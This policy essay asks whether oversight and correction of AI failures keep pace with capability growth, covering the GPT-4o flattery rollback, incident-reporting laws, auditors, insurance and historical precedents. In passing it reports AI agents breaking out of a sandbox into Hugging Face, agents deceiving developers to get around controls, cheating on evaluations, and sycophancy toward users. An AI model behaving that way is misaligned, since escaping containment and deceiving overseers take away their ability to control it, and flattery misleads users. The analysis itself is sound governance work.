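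The size of the acceleration is uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at only about 65% of the pace they had predicted in their *AI 2027* scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. The research group Epoch AI found that AI improved faster after reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem in writing before answering, but one of its four measures showed no acceleration. A safety team would still be unwise to plan on having as much time for each correction as it had in 2025.

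### Slow adoption and faster repair

Kapoor and colleagues expect slow organisational change to limit AI's effects on society. For harm from widespread use, correction therefore has to keep pace with adoption, which is much slower than the growth in METR's time horizon.

Slow adoption would not have prevented the containment failures of 2026, and organisations that adopt AI slowly may also be slow to install fixes. For example, a hospital that took two years to approve a tool may take many months to approve its replacement.

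AI can speed up correction by finding and repairing faults. Anthropic used Claude to search far more transcripts than its staff could have read, although the first search missed a break-in. Other steps still depend on people. METR could in theory finish the test runs for one time-horizon measurement in about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks, partly because equipment breaks and human reviewers have to check suspected cheating. In METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. AI is likely to help most with faults that have a clear test and least with deciding what to test for.

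Suppose AI makes both development and a share f of the loop s times as fast. The number of doublings during one loop becomes:

(L ÷ D) × (f + s × (1 − f))

With an eight-month loop and a four-month doubling time, there are two doublings per loop, a factor of 4. Suppose AI doubles the speed of development (s = 2) but doubles the speed of only half the loop (f = 0.5). The loop shrinks from eight months to six, but the doubling time shrinks from four months to two, so there are three doublings per loop, a factor of 8. The factor stays at 4 only if every part of the loop becomes twice as fast.

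Kapoor and colleagues describe a similar bottleneck in medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They ask whether trials can become faster without being less safe. The same question applies to AI safety, because engineers who write a fix in an hour may still need months of use to learn whether it works.

### Flattery and mental health

Developers already start correcting some failures within days. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering. Users complained within days, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows by less than 2% in three days.

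OpenAI could respond quickly because anyone could see the flattery in a single reply, millions of people were using the model, and it ran on the company's own servers. OpenAI could also restore a previous version, which let it stop the failure before finding its cause. Some testers had felt before release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its other tests and a trial with users looked good. It had no specific test for sycophancy, and afterwards it decided to add one to its release process. Withdrawing the update removed an extreme case of sycophancy but not the general tendency.

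Effects on users' mental health are much harder to correct quickly. Someone may come to depend on a chatbot over many months without any single reply looking wrong. Relatives or doctors may notice the change before the developer does, but they may not know about the conversations. Even if someone suspects the chatbot, researchers still have to establish whether it made users worse or whether people who were already becoming ill used it more.

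Suppose a study needs six months to recruit users, a year to follow them and six months to analyse the results (invented figures). It would take two years, long enough for the time horizon to double six times, a 64-fold increase. AI could speed up the recruitment and analysis but not the year in which the harm develops. The findings would be most useful if they concerned behaviour that persists in newer chatbots, such as agreeing with a user's delusions. Developers could also look for earlier signs, such as users saying they have stopped seeing friends, much as biologists can measure eggshell thickness without waiting for a bird population to collapse.

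### Making development wait for correction

Developers could also slow AI development so that correction keeps pace. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that they adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measures. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Developers would then wait as long as the safety work took, whereas a pause with a fixed end date can expire before anyone has learned enough.

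Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wants to work on shared measures but sees problems with using loss as the limit. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises two of them. Companies would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Lorica gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, so a limit on loss alone would not have delayed that advance.

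## Whether developers and governments act on incident reports

California's law on AI incidents, SB 53, had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. But an official from that office told state legislators in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The public learned about the break-in because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it.

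An incident report improves safety only if it reaches someone who can demand changes or other developers who can learn from it. Developers must also lose something when they are careless, or competition will not favour careful ones.

### What developers must report

Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds of critical safety incident that SB 53 covers. Three require actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to elicit such deception. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, amendments limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

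Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, so only the fourth category could have applied. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Whether the exclusion applies is arguable, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking rather than deception. Even without the exclusion, the state would have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

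New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adopts California's definition and probably would not have covered the break-in either. Illinois has also passed a law that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone most duties for such systems until December 2027 or later. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents, and a code of practice from July 2025 explains how to meet it. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, so the code is the most likely of these rules to cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

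| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Near misses | What other developers learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only some cases of deception | An anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same definition as California | 72 hours | Same as California | Annual reports from a new state office |
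| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | No | Nothing routinely; reports go to national authorities |
| EU code of practice | Serious incident with a general-purpose model | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Only as background to a serious incident | Nothing routinely; reports go to the EU's AI Office |

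Other developers do not quickly learn what went wrong under any of these rules. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, according to the statute's text on the legal website Counsel Stack. The Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information from 1 January 2027, so none was due in the law's first year. Developers may not learn much from that report, because the law covers so few companies. In January 2026 the only frontier developers publicly known to be covered were OpenAI and xAI, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. A summary detailed enough to help engineers would make the company easy to identify.

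Members of the public can also submit reports to the state, but they are unlikely to see failures that happen in a company's internal tests. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and says California still has to ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents.

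Most other countries have less in place. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Enforcement and candour

Governments want incident reports so that regulators can punish carelessness and engineers can learn what went wrong. These purposes often conflict because people are less frank with someone who can punish them. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim compared reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, rail, pesticides and healthcare, and found that few systems serve both purposes.

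Compulsory reporting can change companies' behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a study of state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. These laws reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies took more care. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. SB 53's exemption for certain tests could become a similar loophole if developers interpret it broadly.

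A law that requires reports only of serious harm misses most of the events people could learn from. In aviation, voluntary reports to NASA cover those events. American railways copied the system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective.

Incident reporting in AI may turn out more like rail's than aviation's. AI developers compete fiercely and already withhold technical details about their models. Labour unions help run some of aviation's other voluntary schemes, but the AI industry has almost no unions. A close partnership between AI companies and their regulator might produce more reports, but it could also make the regulator too sympathetic to the companies.

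Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for separate purposes. A regulator could require developers to send a brief notice of any serious event within days and explain it later, while their engineers report near misses in confidence to a body that cannot fine anyone. SB 53 mixes the two awkwardly. It offers confidentiality, which is most useful for near misses, but hardly covers them.

Each additional reporting system also adds paperwork. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates, which makes the data hard to combine. California has partly anticipated this problem by allowing itself to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, if one is adopted.

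### Reasons to keep quiet

A developer that reports a failure may lose customers to a competitor that had the same failure and said nothing. Lawyers may also use the report against the developer in court. Wei and Heim note that some companies keep fewer records for this reason, and that manufacturers have used confidential settlements to keep product defects from the public. In one survey of healthcare workers, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

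OpenAI faced consequences of this kind after its disclosure in July 2026. California's attorney general announced an investigation, and members of Congress demanded internal records, with little success. A company that had never searched its own logs would have avoided both the investigation and the demands.

Suppose, with invented figures, that disclosing a failure costs a developer $20 million in lawsuits and lost business, while hiding it costs $100 million if somebody finds out and nothing otherwise. Disclosure is then cheaper on average only if the chance of discovery is above 20% (20 ÷ 100). SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Adding one such penalty to the cost of being found out lowers the threshold only to 19.8% (20 ÷ 101). Legal protection that halved the cost of disclosure would lower it to 10%, and closer outside inspection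 would help by making discovery more likely.

Money does not fully explain how developers act. Anthropic disclosed break-ins that at least two of the victims had not noticed. It did so nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, when admitting such a failure probably looked less damaging than it would have a month earlier.

### Outside auditors

Auditors could find incidents that a company has missed or would rather not report. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, covers audits, internal controls and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Its commitments are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution"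 crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. These deadlines make the accord more concrete than many voluntary pledges. But the auditors are due before the standards, so at first each company and its auditor may have to decide for themselves what counts as a good result.

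The value of an audit also depends on what the auditor may examine. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine only 18 days of the agents' activity and asked them not to judge its safeguards or response. A paid auditor could face similar limits unless a law or a common standard guarantees access to the records.

Audits are also voluntary in California. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes a new law that lets developers volunteer for an audit by a state-approved organisation. If someone later sues the developer, a court may take the audit into account. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft recommendations by 16 November on compulsory verification and wider incident reporting.

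### Who responds after a failure

A company can act quickly when everyone knows who is responsible for an incident, as two self-driving car accidents show. After one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, Uber immediately suspended all self-driving operations, and several states began investigations. After a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, California suspended Cruise's permits, in part because, it said, the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Cruise stopped operating nationwide and never recovered its position, while Waymo continued to expand.

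A company with a serious failure lost its place to a competitor, which is a form of selection. The episode may also have taught the industry to be honest with regulators. But one crash can result from bad luck as well as bad practice, and Waymo's later trouble with school buses shows that the surviving company still had serious faults to correct.

Abraham and colleagues contrast these cases with deepfakes. Users had copied deepfake software thousands of times before any government was ready to act, and nobody can recall a program from anonymous users around the world. A regulator can order a company such as xAI to change what its own chatbot produces, but it has no comparable power over a program on someone's laptop.

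Rules are easier to enforce on the platforms that spread deepfake images than on the people who make them. Abraham and colleagues found that their adjusted measure of deepfake risk fell by 1.78 standard deviations after TikTok introduced a policy on manipulated media in August 2020, whereas broad measures such as the EU AI Act had no such effect. The comparison is weak because the incident database contained hardly any deepfake cases in 2020. Still, rules plausibly work better when they apply to a company that can remove the material.

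Even when a company can be identified, it does not always respond. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database. Editors had tagged reports as responses for only 48 of these incidents, and 97% of those reports were not official responses from a developer or deployer. Many recorded the reactions of victims or legislators, or remarks to a journalist in which the company often blamed someone else. Only five reports were official, proactive statements, and these expressed an intention to improve without explaining what the company had learned or would do differently.

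Companies probably act more often than these figures show. The editors began tagging responses only in 2023, and a company can repair a fault without announcing it, though other developers can't learn from a repair they don't know about.

The same company had both developed and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with tagged responses. Richards and colleagues conclude that accountability does not improve when it is clear who is responsible, but only 48 incidents had tagged responses, so the gap amounts to about six cases and could be chance. They also tentatively suggest that companies respond more seriously to organisations than to individual users. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages, but it began a formal investigation within a month when a later product harmed an organisation.

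Anger over an incident can prompt a response even when nobody knows who made the software. In 2023 students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, circulated AI-generated nude images of female classmates. Police recovered no images, which hampered their investigation. Parents organised, the school promised to teach students about the misuse of AI, and the case became part of a campaign for new laws. Such laws may deter students and compensate victims, but they do not make the software safer.

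Courts can force more specific changes. Detroit's police tightened their rules on face recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. The victims could identify the police force and the decision that harmed them, which is harder for someone harmed by a social media algorithm.

### When a warning changes policy

Warning shots have changed policy before, as thalidomide did in the United States. The drug was sold as a sedative in West Germany from 1957 and caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in many countries. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the drug without better evidence of safety. When newspapers reported her story in July 1962, Congress was already considering a drug bill from Senator Estes Kefauver, which opponents had weakened. Congress strengthened the bill and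 passed it that October. The law required drug makers to prove that new medicines worked and to report harmful side effects.

After the thalidomide disaster, Congress used the public alarm to pass a bill it already had, and only parts of that bill addressed the failure. Its requirement that drugs be proven effective would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because thalidomide worked as a sedative. People who want a particular response to an AI disaster therefore have good reason to draft it in advance.

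After the American hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed in September 1998, Congress reduced oversight of derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. The fund had borrowed heavily to trade them, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, fearing the damage would spread, arranged for a group of banks to put in about $3.6 billion. Brooksley Born, who led the agency that regulates futures trading, had already proposed examining whether privately traded derivatives needed new rules. Congress temporarily barred her agency from making any, and in 2000 it exempted most of these contracts from the agency's oversight. In 2008 the government had to rescue the insurer AIG, which had sold huge amounts of one such derivative.

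Kefauver's supporters could point to injured children and a drug that had plainly caused the injuries. The hedge fund's rescue had worked, most of the losses fell on investors, and officials could blame one fund's borrowing instead of the wider market. An AI failure may similarly be easier to dismiss if the company contains it quickly.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required the largest AI developers to undergo annual outside audits and keep the ability to shut down their models. Eight of the state's members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", and he vetoed it. In 2026 OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, asked for its weaker successor, SB 53, to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

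Two of the letter's signatories, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local after the break-in that they did not regret opposing SB 1047. Khanna wanted a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning instead, so he did take the break-in seriously. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. He was running for Congress at the time and had an obvious interest in being proved right.

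Even when a warning persuades legislators, a law takes time to come into force. According to Moses, California's bills usually take effect the January after they pass, unless two-thirds of legislators agree to act sooner. A bill passed in 2027 would normally apply from January 2028, about 18 months after the break-in. If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 23-fold in those 18 months (2^(18/4)).

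### Insurance as a source of selection

Insurance could make careless practices expensive even before a new law is passed or a disaster happens. Trout and colleagues give two precedents. American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to manage the new dangers of electricity. The Closed Claims Project later pooled malpractice claims to find better medical practices, which helped to reduce deaths sharply.

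Most insured AI risk still falls under "silent" cover, meaning older policies that do not mention AI and are not priced for it, so a careless company may pay the same premium as a careful one. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

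Some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related losses from their policies. A company without this cover must pay for any failure itself, which gives it a strong reason to be careful, but victims may get nothing if the company cannot afford to pay.

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $10 million claim, for an expected cost of $200,000 a year. If the customer halves that chance by limiting what the agent can do, the insurer can reduce the annual premium by about $100,000. Even a customer that has never had an incident then has a reason to limit the agent, provided that doing so costs less than the reduction. Trout and colleagues also want insurers to require a technical investigation before settling a major claim. If insurers shared the findings, other customers could learn from failures that never reached the news.

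This incentive weakens as the possible harm grows, because a company and its insurer can pay only so much. Suppose a disaster would cost society $1 trillion and has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year, but the developer and its insurer could pay at most $10 billion. The expected harm is $100 million a year, of which they would pay only $1 million. A precaution that cost $5 million a year and halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $50 million a year, but it would save the developer and its insurer only $500,000, less than the precaution costs.

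Trout and colleagues suggest covering the largest losses with catastrophe bonds, government support and a mutual insurer for developers of the most advanced models. Government support would help compensate victims, but it could further weaken developers' incentive to improve safety unless safer developers paid less for the support. Members of a mutual insurer would share the cost of one another's failures, so each would have a financial reason to check how carefully the others test their models.
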